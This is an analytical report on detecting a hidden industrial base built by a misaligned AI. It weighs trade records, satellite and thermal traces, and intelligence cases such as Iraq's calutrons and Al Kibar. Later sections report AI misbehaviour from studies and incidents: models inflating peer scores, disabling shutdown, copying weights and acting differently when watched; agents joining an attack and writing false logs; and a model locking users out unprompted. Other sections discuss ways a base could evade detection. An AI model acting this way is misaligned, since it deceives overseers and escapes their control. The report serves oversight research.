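At 90 per cent closure, the base receives about ten containers a week. At 99 per cent it receives one, which neighbours and port officials would hardly notice. The real totals would be somewhat higher, because the base would also need replacement parts and supplies such as lubricants.

Purchases also grow with the base. If the base doubles again in the second year and closure stays at 90 per cent, it must buy 20,000 tonnes. Keeping purchases at 10,000 tonnes would require closure of 95 per cent in the second year and 97.5 per cent in the third. A fast-growing base must therefore start making more of the things it used to buy each year, or leave more records.

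In their NASA study, Freitas and Gilbreath report early estimates that space factories could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. Those estimates were for factories that made particular products and did not copy themselves, so they are only a rough guide to a self-expanding base. They call the remaining 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, because the factory would need them in small amounts but could not make them.

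Full closure is difficult because each machine added to make parts needs parts of its own. To make its own bearings, for example, a base needs grinding machines, which need motors, sensors and abrasives. The list never ends if making each part requires more than one new kind of part on average, but it eventually ends if the average is below one. Human industry as a whole makes all its own machines, but the NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient industry could be.

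### Trading purchases for mines

A base could buy less if it mined its own raw materials, but it would then need more land. Freitas and Gilbreath compare three factory designs by extraction ratio, the tonnes of raw soil a factory must process for each tonne of finished product. All three could get more than 90 per cent of their materials at ratios between 2 and 14. Getting all the materials raised the ratio to 45 for the simplest design, which used 18 chemical elements, and to 2,984 for a design based on the materials used by American industry, which needed 84 elements.

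A base adding 100,000 tonnes a year would have to process 1.4 million tonnes of soil at a ratio of 14, 4.5 million at a ratio of 45, and almost 300 million at a ratio of 2,984. These ratios are for lunar soil, in which many useful elements are extremely scarce. Ores on Earth are much richer, so the totals would be lower, but ores of different metals are often found in different places. A base that mined its own copper, nickel and lithium would probably need several mines, each visible from above, and a way to move ore between them.

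Henry Ford came close to this kind of independence at his River Rouge works outside Detroit, which he began building in 1918. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how the plant took in raw materials and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. Ford owned iron mines in Michigan, coalfields in West Virginia and Kentucky, and rubber plantations in Brazil. The works covered 1,100 acres and had about 100 miles of internal railway. Ford depended on few suppliers, but what he built to replace them was easy to see.

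### The last things a base would buy

Advanced chips would probably be the most important items that a nearly self-sufficient base still bought. Freitas and Merkle quote another researcher, who explains that it takes many tons of machinery to produce a few ounces of microchips, so a growing factory has good reason to import the chips and leave the machinery for later. They estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it.

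Measuring closure by mass can therefore make a base look more independent than it is. In the example above, a base that made 99.99 per cent of its new equipment would buy only 10 tonnes. But 10 tonnes of processors would still be a very large order, and the base could not run its robots without them.

The same goods are the easiest to trace because few companies make them. An investigator could not question all the thousands of firms that sell steel beams about an unusual customer, but if only five firms make a certain grade of bearing or a very pure chemical for etching chips, the investigator can ask each for its customer list and look for buyers nobody recognises. This reverses the method used in Pakistan, because the investigator starts with the sellers and needs no list of suspects. For AI chips, registers that follow each chip from factory to owner would make the search even easier.

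Suppliers of complicated equipment also know more about their customers than suppliers of steel do. They install the machines, train people to use them, send spare parts and update the software. A customer who buys a machine tool that cuts to a thousandth of a millimetre will need help with it for years, and the supplier may wonder why the customer has no workers to train.

This advantage has limits. A manufacturer's customer list usually ends with the first sale, so investigators also need resellers' records. Khan's network obtained specialised centrifuge parts by paying a general engineering company to make them, so that purchase would not have appeared on a centrifuge maker's customer list.

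### Buyers with nothing obvious to hide

Most of what an industrial base would buy is common, such as cables, pipes, cement and motors, which companies trade in huge quantities every day. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report by the American Office of Technology Assessment, found that most equipment for making chemical and biological weapons has civilian uses, so governments find it much harder to monitor than the specialised equipment for making nuclear materials. Most of a robot-run base's purchases would be similarly hard to monitor, though its chips and a few precision machines would be easier.

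The buyer may also not need front companies. An automated mining firm with a registered owner could order 500 containers of machinery under its own name and pay its taxes. The records would then show the site's size and growth rate quite accurately, but an honest competitor's records would look the same.

Screening can still narrow the search. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 honest automated firms and one hidden base buy similar goods, and that a program flags 1 per cent of the honest firms and has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the base. Investigators could visit all of the flagged firms, which would number about 100 and probably include the base. If the program flagged 10 per cent of the honest firms, they would have about 1,000 to examine and might never reach the base. The false-alarm rate, which the NTI pilot could not measure, therefore matters as much as the chance of spotting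 the base.

Trade records can reveal something about a buyer's purpose when the purchases do not fit the buyer's explanation, as with the bacterial growth medium that Iraq could not account for. An investigator could look for a similar mismatch at an automated firm, which would buy large amounts of equipment and sell very little if it used nearly all its output to expand. Its tax returns and customs records might show this, and its bank records would show who was paying.

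Yet an honest start-up's accounts could look the same. Even if investigators proved that the firm had lied about its product, they would not know that a misaligned AI was behind it. Purchases of growth medium suggested germs because it has few other uses, whereas robots, processors and power equipment have thousands of uses.

### If suppliers, ports and lorries run themselves

Automation may also spread through the companies that serve the base. Today a sales engineer might wonder about an order, a customs officer might open a crate, and a driver might remember an empty site. If software takes the order, automated cranes unload the ship and driverless lorries make the delivery, none of these people would be there to notice anything unusual.

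Replacing workers with robots might remove fewer useful witnesses than it seems. Scomi's workers made thousands of centrifuge parts, and its managers said they had no idea what the parts were for. Most people who handle a cargo see only a box and a label. Specialists at the few firms that make hard-to-produce equipment are the most likely to recognise a strange order, and those firms will probably keep some specialists for longer than ports keep crane drivers.

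Automated logistics could also leave much better records. A driverless lorry logs its route, and an automated port can weigh and photograph every container. If ordering systems gave each buyer one permanent identity, investigators would spend less time working out whether two differently spelled names belong to the same company. Software could check every order, whereas a salesman sees only his own. This help is overdue, because according to Arterburn and colleagues the volume of global trade transactions is about 20 times what it was when governments designed the nuclear export controls.

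But somebody still has to read the records. An ordering system will report only what it was programmed to report, unless it can detect a problem its designers did not foresee. Companies may delete their logs after a few months or refuse to share them with a foreign government. Automation would therefore probably help investigators follow a buyer they already suspect, but make it less likely that a stranger alerts them to a new one.

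Governments could replace some of the lost witnesses with inspectors. Under an American programme called Blue Lantern, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites as a model, the State Department checks certain arms sales before it grants a licence, before the goods leave and after they arrive. Under a similar programme, an inspector could visit the buyer of a precision machine to check whether it was at the location given in the licence application. The inspector would not need anyone at the site to talk, but the government would need to know which machine to ask about and have the right to enter the site.

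## What physical traces would remain?

A base that bought nothing would still have to dig, build, consume power and get rid of heat. Instruments can detect all of this whether people or robots do the work. Human workers also leave traces, such as full car parks and phone signals, that a base run by robots would not.

| Trace | What detects it | What it mainly reveals | If robots replace the workers |
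|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, buildings, spoil | Optical satellites, aircraft | Existence and scale | Little change |
| Substations, power lines, generators | Optical satellites, utility records | Existence and scale | Little change |
| Waste heat | Thermal satellites, drones | Scale, and whether the plant is running | Little change |
| Exhaust gases, dust, particles | Satellite sensors, air and soil samples | Scale, and sometimes purpose | Little change |
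| Roads, railways, freight | Satellites, traffic counters, neighbours | Existence and rough scale | Fewer cars, the same freight |
| Car parks, housing, canteens, phones | Satellites, location data | Existence, staff numbers and working hours | Almost all of it disappears |

### Construction and spoil

Large sites are easiest to see while they are being built. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, needs a plot larger than 450 football pitches, a few thousand builders and about two years of work, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Even free satellite images with ten-metre pixels can show cleared land and new buildings.

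The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images with a developer's announcements. In April 2025 the company Khazna said that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was nearing completion only in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of computers a hall will hold. Robot builders would have to follow the same order of work, so analysts could track their progress the same way.

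Mining leaves a growing heap of waste. The upper figure for NASA's lunar factories is 14 tonnes of soil processed for each tonne of product. At that ratio, a base that added 100,000 tonnes of equipment a year would leave 1.3 million tonnes of waste a year. If the waste weighs 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre, a heap ten metres high would cover about eight hectares after one year. Richer ores would make the heap smaller. Tunnelling would not avoid the problem, because the excavated rock would also need to be put somewhere.

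A waste heap shows that somebody is mining and roughly how much, but it reveals little about the purpose, because a misaligned AI's copper mine would have the same heap as anyone else's.

### Electricity and heat

The computers alone could need a lot of power. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives the demand of a server with eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, as 10,200 watts. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 130 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling.

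Newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s and supplies its computers with 237 MW. Epoch expects the site to have the capacity of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW by late 2028. The power needed for the work of 100,000 H100s would fall from 119 MW to 44 MW, so a fixed amount of computing becomes harder to find by its power use each year.

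Heavy industry has no comparable way to shrink its power demand. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, and physics limits how far engineers can reduce that. A smelter producing only 10,000 tonnes a year would need 16 MW around the clock.

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a site in Texas, probably taken in 2023 by a satellite owned by the British company SatVu. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu says such images can show details 3.5 metres across by day or night, and could also be used to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns. These claims come from the company that sells the images, and its first satellite failed in December 2023.

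Thermal images would be especially useful for monitoring a site without workers. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images better for tracking construction than for checking whether a finished data centre is running, because parked vehicles may be the main sign of activity once the building is complete. A robot-run plant could have an empty car park at full output, but it would still give off heat.

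Neither heat nor power consumption identifies the owner's purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate that roughly 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) still use the same source, giving its full range of 335 to 1,325 and noting that it probably missed company-owned and Chinese sites. The estimate also predates most of the boom in AI construction, so the present number must be higher. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

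Other businesses also draw a steady 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten mention smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A utility could list all its customers with such a load, but someone would still have to find out what each one used the power for.

### What a satellite survey finds and misses

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public survey of AI data centres. It began with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and had reached 86 by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by December the survey covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest is missing because the survey gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, not because it is hidden.

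Epoch's analysts distinguish data centres from warehouses by their cooling units with rows of fans, lines of backup generators, and a nearby substation. They estimate the computers' power use from the size and number of the fans. Their estimate of cooling capacity for one Google building in Omaha, 210.5 MW, almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. In other cases the results were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference figure, although Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data.

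The survey is thus good at measuring a known site, but it depends on other sources to find one. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from a company announcement, a news report, a database or a post on social media. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched pictures of the county and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. The builders of a hidden base would not announce it, and analysts would not know which county to search or what the buildings looked like. Some data centres are also hard to recognise from above. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

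Smaller data centres are even harder to detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10 MW data centre may have cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual at buildings that small, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A 1 MW data centre can use the same sort of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kW, enough power for about 100 H100s, a data centre fits in a shipping container.

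Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample of satellite pictures and missed the four smaller ones. Their 10 MW limit rests largely on this one small test. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not involve deliberate hiding. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

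An industrial base would be easier to see than its computers alone, because it also needs mines, furnaces and a power station. If the owner spread these over many small sites, each would need its own road and power supply. Baker and colleagues expect an extremely scattered network of computers to involve many accomplices who might talk, but robots could do much of the accomplices' work.

### Emissions and traffic

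Exhaust and dust can reveal more than heat about what a plant does. Satellites can measure sulphur dioxide from large smelters, and air or soil samples can show which metals a plant is processing. These measurements usually identify the industry but not what the owner plans to do with its products.

Emissions are also regulated, so investigators can check a site against its permits. The Federation of American Scientists describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. Residents could learn that the site was burning more gas than its permits allowed without help from anyone inside the company, but they already knew where the site was and who owned it.

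Freight traffic depends on how much the base moves between its sites. If a mine sent 1.4 million tonnes of raw material a year to a distant plant in 25-tonne lorries, one would leave about every nine minutes, day and night. Each satellite picture might show only a few lorries, but the road itself would be visible, as would a railway or conveyor belt that replaced it. A plant beside the mine would need far less transport, and the remaining traffic might be little more than containers of goods bought from outside.

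### The traces that leave with the workers

Human workers need a lot of space outside the workplace. Hanford, the Manhattan Project's plutonium site, had a town for its employees, and the Soviet germ-weapons network kept many of its staff in closed cities. A remote plant with 5,000 workers needs beds, kitchens, sewage works and buses, and its workers may bring families who need schools. Analysts can estimate the size of a workforce from such buildings and see shift changes in the traffic. Robots need garages and charging points, which could fit inside the factory.

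Workers also carry devices that reveal where they are. In November 2017 Strava, whose app records runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of about a billion activities without naming the users. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that the map showed the layout of military bases. Few local people in parts of Syria and Afghanistan used the app, so the routes that foreign soldiers jogged stood out as bright lines.

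Satellites had already photographed many of these bases. The map also showed that people were there, which paths they used and, in some places, where they patrolled. The soldiers hadn't meant to disclose this, and most had probably never thought about the app's privacy settings. A robot-run base would have almost no accidental leaks of this kind, except from visiting contractors and any human builders it needed.

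A steelworks that is hot all night but has no cars outside would look strange today, though less so as unmanned factories spread. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines already need few staff. An empty car park would still help expose a false statement by the owner. If a company claimed to employ 400 people at a plant but no vehicles ever arrived, investigators would have good reason to doubt its other claims.

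### Iraq's calutrons

Investigators learned about Iraq's secret uranium programme from both human sources and physical traces, and each helped them understand the other. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had not discovered that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq had put much of its effort into calutrons, while analysts looking for such work mostly expected centrifuges. Calutrons are machines that use powerful magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms needed for a bomb follow a tighter curve, so the machine can collect them separately.

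The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then largely abandoned the method because it needed so much equipment and electricity. Few people thought another country would revive it. Satellites had photographed Iraq's main calutron plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, but analysts had not recognised its purpose. The plant had no conspicuous fence of its own, and its power came from a substation some distance away.

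One clue reportedly came from clothing. During the crisis before the war, Iraq had held foreigners as human shields at important sites, including its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. Later accounts say American laboratories examined freed hostages' clothes and found uranium particles whose composition pointed to calutrons. Natural uranium contains a nearly fixed proportion of the lighter atoms, so a different proportion means that somebody has processed it.

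In the spring of 1991 an Iraqi engineer surrendered to American troops in northern Iraq. He correctly described the calutron programme and told them about sites they had not identified. He also reportedly claimed, apparently wrongly, that Iraq had made about 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors never found anything close to that amount.

Satellite pictures showed Iraqis moving large metal discs, which a veteran of the American calutron programme recognised as magnet parts. In late June IAEA inspectors caught up with a convoy of lorries carrying such equipment near Fallujah and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to its own calutron programme in early July.

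Accounts differ about when the laboratories had their results and who saw them, so it is hard to say how much the defector contributed. He seems to have told the inspectors where to look, and the discs then gave them proof that Iraq could not explain away. A plant run by robots would have needed the same magnets and could have shed the same particles. But no engineer would have surrendered, and no hostages would have carried dust out on their clothes. Inspectors would have had to get inside and collect samples themselves, as the IAEA now does routinely.

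Physical evidence is unusually useful for detecting uranium enrichment because enriched uranium has few innocent explanations. A robot factory, by contrast, releases nothing that would distinguish a misaligned AI's products from anyone else's.

### A model of the race between hiding and finding

States hiding an industrial base and states looking for one will both have better tools in future. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies that help states build secret nuclear weapons, such as 3D printing and AI advice that replaces scarce experts, and technologies that help others detect them, such as thermal satellites and software that searches trade data.

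The model gives each side a score. The score for hiding, P, starts at 20 and rises smoothly towards a limit of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the time in years and g sets how fast the technology improves. The score for detection, D, starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments tend to improve their detectors only after a crisis. It gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores:

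Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

If hiding is far ahead of detection, the chance of detection falls to a minimum of 10 per cent. Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year. In a second version of the model, this rate can rise to as much as four times that level once hiding becomes much easier. They also test a "moonshot", in which governments make three large improvements to detection by year six. The table gives the expected number of undetected programmes over ten years.

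| Hiding technology initially doubles every | Usual detectors | Moonshot | Usual detectors, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Large early improvements therefore work well against slow progress in hiding but hardly at all against the fastest progress, unless they also change the number of attempts. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments facing such rapid progress should put more effort into controlling the technology and reducing states' desire for weapons.

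The paper presents the model as a way to organise thinking, and the model's results follow closely from its assumptions. At a constant 0.05 attempts a year with a 10 per cent minimum chance of detection, the ten-year total cannot exceed 0.45, even if detectors never improve. The paper also claims that raising the minimum from 10 to 15 per cent halves the total in the fastest scenarios, but its equation gives a reduction of less than 6 per cent.

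The model fits a hidden AI base poorly in two other ways. Each programme in the model has only one chance of being detected, when it starts, whereas a base that operates for years could be found in any year. Allison and Herzog also explicitly exclude AI systems that pursue their own goals.

The model can still illustrate what losing human sources might do. It does not separate them from other means of detection, so any figure for their contribution is a guess. If they provided 10 of the detectors' points, removing them would raise the slow-progress total from 0.17 to about 0.24. The loss would matter most while the two sides were nearly level, because 10 points would make little difference if either were far ahead.

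### When technical evidence becomes unreliable

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) expects human sources to become more valuable. He is a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, and wrote the article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, though the views are his own. He argues that AI will make good technical collection cheap for everyone, so a country will gain its advantage from what only people can find out. He also expects AI to put large amounts of false information into the channels that intelligence agencies monitor.

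Mulligan imagines a country that makes ten fake phone calls for every real one worth hearing. An agency that intercepted them all could not tell which were real, but an agent inside the government might know. He accepts that AI will help dishonest agents too. A fabricator like Curveball, who made up claims that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, could now produce convincing documents and photographs to support his story.

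Allison and Herzog want governments to invest in better instruments, while Mulligan warns that interpreting what instruments collect will increasingly require people. A base without workers would be a problem on either view, because investigators would depend on technical collection just when it was filling with false information, and would have nobody inside to help them sort it. Mulligan's argument assumes that people still have some access to the information that matters, and he acknowledges that human intelligence becomes less valuable as fewer people have that access.

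The flood of false information would affect some technical evidence much more than the rest. A capable AI can generate a million emails for very little, but to fake the heat of a 100 MW plant it would have to use about 100 MW, and to fake a heap of mining waste it would have to move the rock. It could still alter satellite pictures by breaking into the computers that store them. Investigators could guard against this by comparing pictures from satellites with separate owners and computer systems, or by sending someone to look.

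Without human sources, investigators would do best to start with physical quantities and use messages and documents mainly to explain them. They could compare a plant's power supply with its waste heat, and the amount of ore its owner mines with the amount of metal the owner reports selling. A large discrepancy would show that the owner's account was incomplete, but to learn what the missing metal was for, investigators would need to enter the plant or read the data on its machines.

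## Could the machines themselves become sources?

Robots keep records that an intelligence service could steal, even though they cannot walk into an embassy as Vladimir Pasechnik did. Some of the AI systems running a base would also have information about its purpose, and one of them might choose to disclose it. Any information that gets out in either way reduces the secrecy the base gains from having no people.

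### What the machines would know

A robot that moves around a plant needs a map of it and instructions about where to go. It probably also stores camera pictures and a list of faults. Investigators who captured one might learn the layout of the site, the parts the robot had handled and the address of the computer that sent its instructions. The former prisoners in Project Wringer described Soviet factories from memory, sometimes years later. A robot's record would be more exact and would be current on the day of capture.

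The program that moves a robot's arm may contain no more information about the base's purpose than a human packer would have. But a system that plans production needs to have information about what the base will make, and the misaligned AI must know why the base is making it. If that AI runs as many copies, thousands of workers could know a purpose that no human builder had ever heard of. An automated workforce could therefore have more members who know the base's purpose, its most important secret, than the human workforce it replaces.

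Investigators would learn different things from a stolen model than from its stolen records. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they normally don't change while it works. A copy of the weights could show how the model tends to behave, but not what it built last month, which would be in its logs, notes and messages. Investigators could ask the copy the same question a thousand times in different words, erasing each attempt before the next, and compare the answers. They couldn't do this with a human defector, who would remember the earlier questions. The model's answers might still be deceptive, though, even if they were consistent.

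Machine records can also be hard to read. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Most transcripts were so long that the investigators used AI agents to do much of the reading. The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also ran on a model that had taken part in the incident, so the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, although the ones the investigators found were small and obvious.

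OpenAI had provided these records voluntarily, and its researchers answered questions about them. An intelligence service with stolen logs would have no such help.

Machines can also attract attention by accident. Earlier that month, agents at OpenAI used a shared software store so heavily that it broke down, which led to a security investigation. This resembles careless talk by a human worker, but it happened on OpenAI's own computers, where the staff were bound to notice. A similar fault inside a hidden base might go unnoticed by any human.

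### The computer and the archive

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in the desert of north-eastern Syria. Israel believed the building was a nuclear reactor for making plutonium, built with North Korean help. Syria has consistently denied this. According to NTI's *Al-Kibar*, the public explanation for the strike came mostly from leaks by American and Israeli officials.

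Before the Israelis had seen inside the building, the evidence was weak. The Jerusalem Post reports that it consisted mainly of phone calls between North Korea and Al Kibar, which America's National Security Agency had intercepted. Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al Kibar*, reports that this changed in March 2007, when agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, secretly entered the Vienna residence of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was at a meeting. They copied his computer's hard drive and installed a program to monitor his later use of the computer.

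The drive held almost three dozen photographs. Ynet, summarising an article by David Makovsky in the *New Yorker*, reports that they showed North Korean workers inside the building and many features it shared with North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Satellites could photograph the building's walls and roof, but these pictures revealed its purpose, much as Vanunu's photographs did for Dimona.

Israel has claimed the strike, but the copying of the computer has only been reported. CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)* makes the same distinction. Code and Dagger's *4 Highlights from Israel's Secret Operation in Syria* notes that Israeli officials apparently would not confirm the Vienna story. Schneier's *Mossad Hacked Syrian Official's Computer* relays a different version from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, in which agents planted the program on an official's computer at a London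 hotel. The Jerusalem Post dates the London operation to late 2006.

Human sources may also have contributed. Another Ynet article reports that Mossad recruited an employee at the reactor, who supplied photographs and a video from inside. It also describes the defection of a man named Askari as an earlier turning point in the search. If this account is right, the employee provided the same kind of evidence as the hard drive, so the case cannot show that the stolen data would have been enough without him.

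The theft of Iran's nuclear archive is better documented because independent experts have seen some of the papers. NTI dates the raid on a warehouse in the Tehran suburbs to the night of 31 January 2018. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced it three months later. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019), in *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, report that the haul included some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs.

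The documents confirmed that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to make nuclear weapons and test one underground. They also showed that the programme had made more technical progress than outsiders knew, and that foreign scientists had helped. Pasechnik had given Britain the same sort of information about Biopreparat, but in Iran's case no insider had to come forward.

Arnold and colleagues could check only part of the story. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that the Israeli government had invited them, and they saw samples of the documents and received Israeli briefings. The estimate that the agents took about a fifth of the archive also comes from Israeli officials.

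Israel Hayom's *How Mossad stole Iran's nuclear playbook* (2025) reports that Israeli intelligence found the warehouse after noticing that Iranian ministry staff were collecting papers from sites around the country and secretly taking them to an industrial area in southern Tehran. The Israelis worked out that the papers all concerned the nuclear programme and spent two years preparing to take them. Gathering the documents in one place had made them easier to steal.

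The archive was also old. According to the Belfer Center's *Iran's Secret Nuclear Documents*, it mainly covers 1999 to 2003, the year Iran's government ordered a halt to most of the programme. Arnold and colleagues could not tell from it what plans, if any, Iran had for nuclear weapons after that. A recent defector from the programme might have been able to tell them.

Both sets of records came from human organisations. Somebody photographed the inside of the Syrian building, and an official reportedly took the pictures abroad on his computer. The Iranian papers existed because people wrote them for other people and kept them. A base run by AI would have no travelling officials and little need for paper, so investigators would probably have to get into its computers or intercept its messages.

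A robot-run industrial base would still need to store plans and divide up work, and the July agents wrote to one another constantly. A spy who got into its computers could also copy everything, whereas the Israelis who took part of the Iranian archive reportedly left about four-fifths of it behind.

### Would an AI report wrongdoing?

An AI might also disclose information without any theft. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long account of how the model behaved in tests. One section covers "high-agency behavior", in which the model acts boldly on its own initiative.

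According to an Anthropic passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model acted most boldly when it faced serious wrongdoing by its users, could operate a computer through a command line, and had an instruction such as "take initiative". In these tests it "frequently" locked users out of their systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police, though Anthropic did not give a rate in the passage. Anthropic added that earlier models had done the same, but less readily. In a summary on its transparency pages, Anthropic wrote that such whistleblowing had appeared only in tests with unusually broad access and special instructions of this kind.

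The tests show that a model can contact outsiders without anyone asking it to report a crime. They also suggest that the model must first recognise the wrongdoing, have some way to reach people and be inclined to act. In a hidden base, the misaligned AI would write the other systems' instructions and decide which systems could send messages outside, so conditions would be much less favourable to disclosure than in the tests. The wrongdoers in the tests were also human rather than AI.

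An AI informant may be sincere and wrong, unlike Curveball, who knew he was lying about Iraq's mobile laboratories. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* quotes Anthropic's warning that the behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. Suppose ten million AI agents work in ordinary businesses and one in 10,000 wrongly reports its employer each year. The authorities would have 1,000 false reports a year to check, and a true one about a hidden industrial base might look no more convincing than the rest.

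### Would an AI report another AI?

Experiments suggest that AI systems often protect one another from people. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models tasks that affected the survival of another AI agent. In one task, the model scored 20 of the other agent's answers. The answers were bad enough to fail, and a failing score meant the agent would be shut down. In another, the model had to delete files from a server that held the other agent's weights. Company records or the model's stored memory showed how well the two had worked together.

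All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown setting or copied its weights to another server, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They did so more often when the two had cooperated well, but gave even an uncooperative agent some protection. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that protecting the other agent "was not mentioned in the prompt at all" (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). In some cases a model pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, and changed the scores when it thought they were not.

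An inflated score is a false report to a human overseer, so these results count against expecting AI systems to inform on each other. But the size of the effect is uncertain. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios but could not confirm the rates. Its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. When Potter and colleagues reran that model with the same set-up, their own results also changed.

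The replication also tested whether the models were protecting the other agent because it was an AI, by replacing it with a human employee who would lose his job if he got a low score. Across four models, the human received about as much protection as the AI had. The models therefore seem reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI. It is somewhat reassuring that they do not appear to side with machines against people, but an agent that covers for all its colleagues would still make a poor informant.

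Other changes had inconsistent effects. More reasoning before acting made Gemini 3 Flash protect the other agent more often, but had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Larger Qwen3.5 models generally protected the other agent less, though not at every step up in size. The replication also tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. Its combined rate of misbehaviour changed little, from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1 per cent, but it copied weights less often and more often behaved differently when monitored. Investigators therefore could not assume that what they learned about one model's loyalty applied to another, or even to a later version of the same one.

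The July 2026 incident provides evidence from outside such invented scenarios. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert people. They used AI systems to search the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach a person. Some raised their concerns with the other agents instead. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but it did not report the others.

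The July agents may have stayed silent partly because they had no obvious person to tell, whereas Claude Opus 4 could email the police in its tests. Neither case shows what the July agents would have done if they had a clear way to report.

### A thousand copies of one conscience

Suppose a base has 1,000 human workers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it at some point in the base's life. If they decide independently, as Grimes's leak formula assumes, exposure is almost certain, because the chance that they all stay silent is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

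Now suppose that the workers are 1,000 copies of one AI model, which always decide alike. Each copy still has a 1 per cent chance of informing, but either they all inform or none does, so the chance of exposure is only 1 per cent. The average number of informants is ten in both cases, but among people the actual number would usually be close to ten.

Real copies will fall between these extremes. In the table, the average chance of informing stays at 1 per cent per worker, and only the relationship between the workers' decisions changes.

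| How the 1,000 workers decide | Chance that at least one informs |
|---|---|
| Every worker decides independently | over 99.99% |
| 100 models with ten copies each, and copies of a model decide alike | 63% |
| Ten models with 100 copies each, and copies of a model decide alike | 10% |
| One model with a 10% chance of being willing to inform; if it is, each copy has a 10% chance of doing so | 10% |
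| One model, and all copies decide alike | 1% |

The case in which the model may be willing to inform is probably the most realistic for a workforce built on a single model. Its copies share a character but meet different circumstances, so they don't all act alike. If the model is willing to inform, at least one of its 1,000 copies almost certainly will, but if it isn't, none will. The chance of exposure therefore cannot rise above the 10 per cent chance that the model is willing, even with a million copies.

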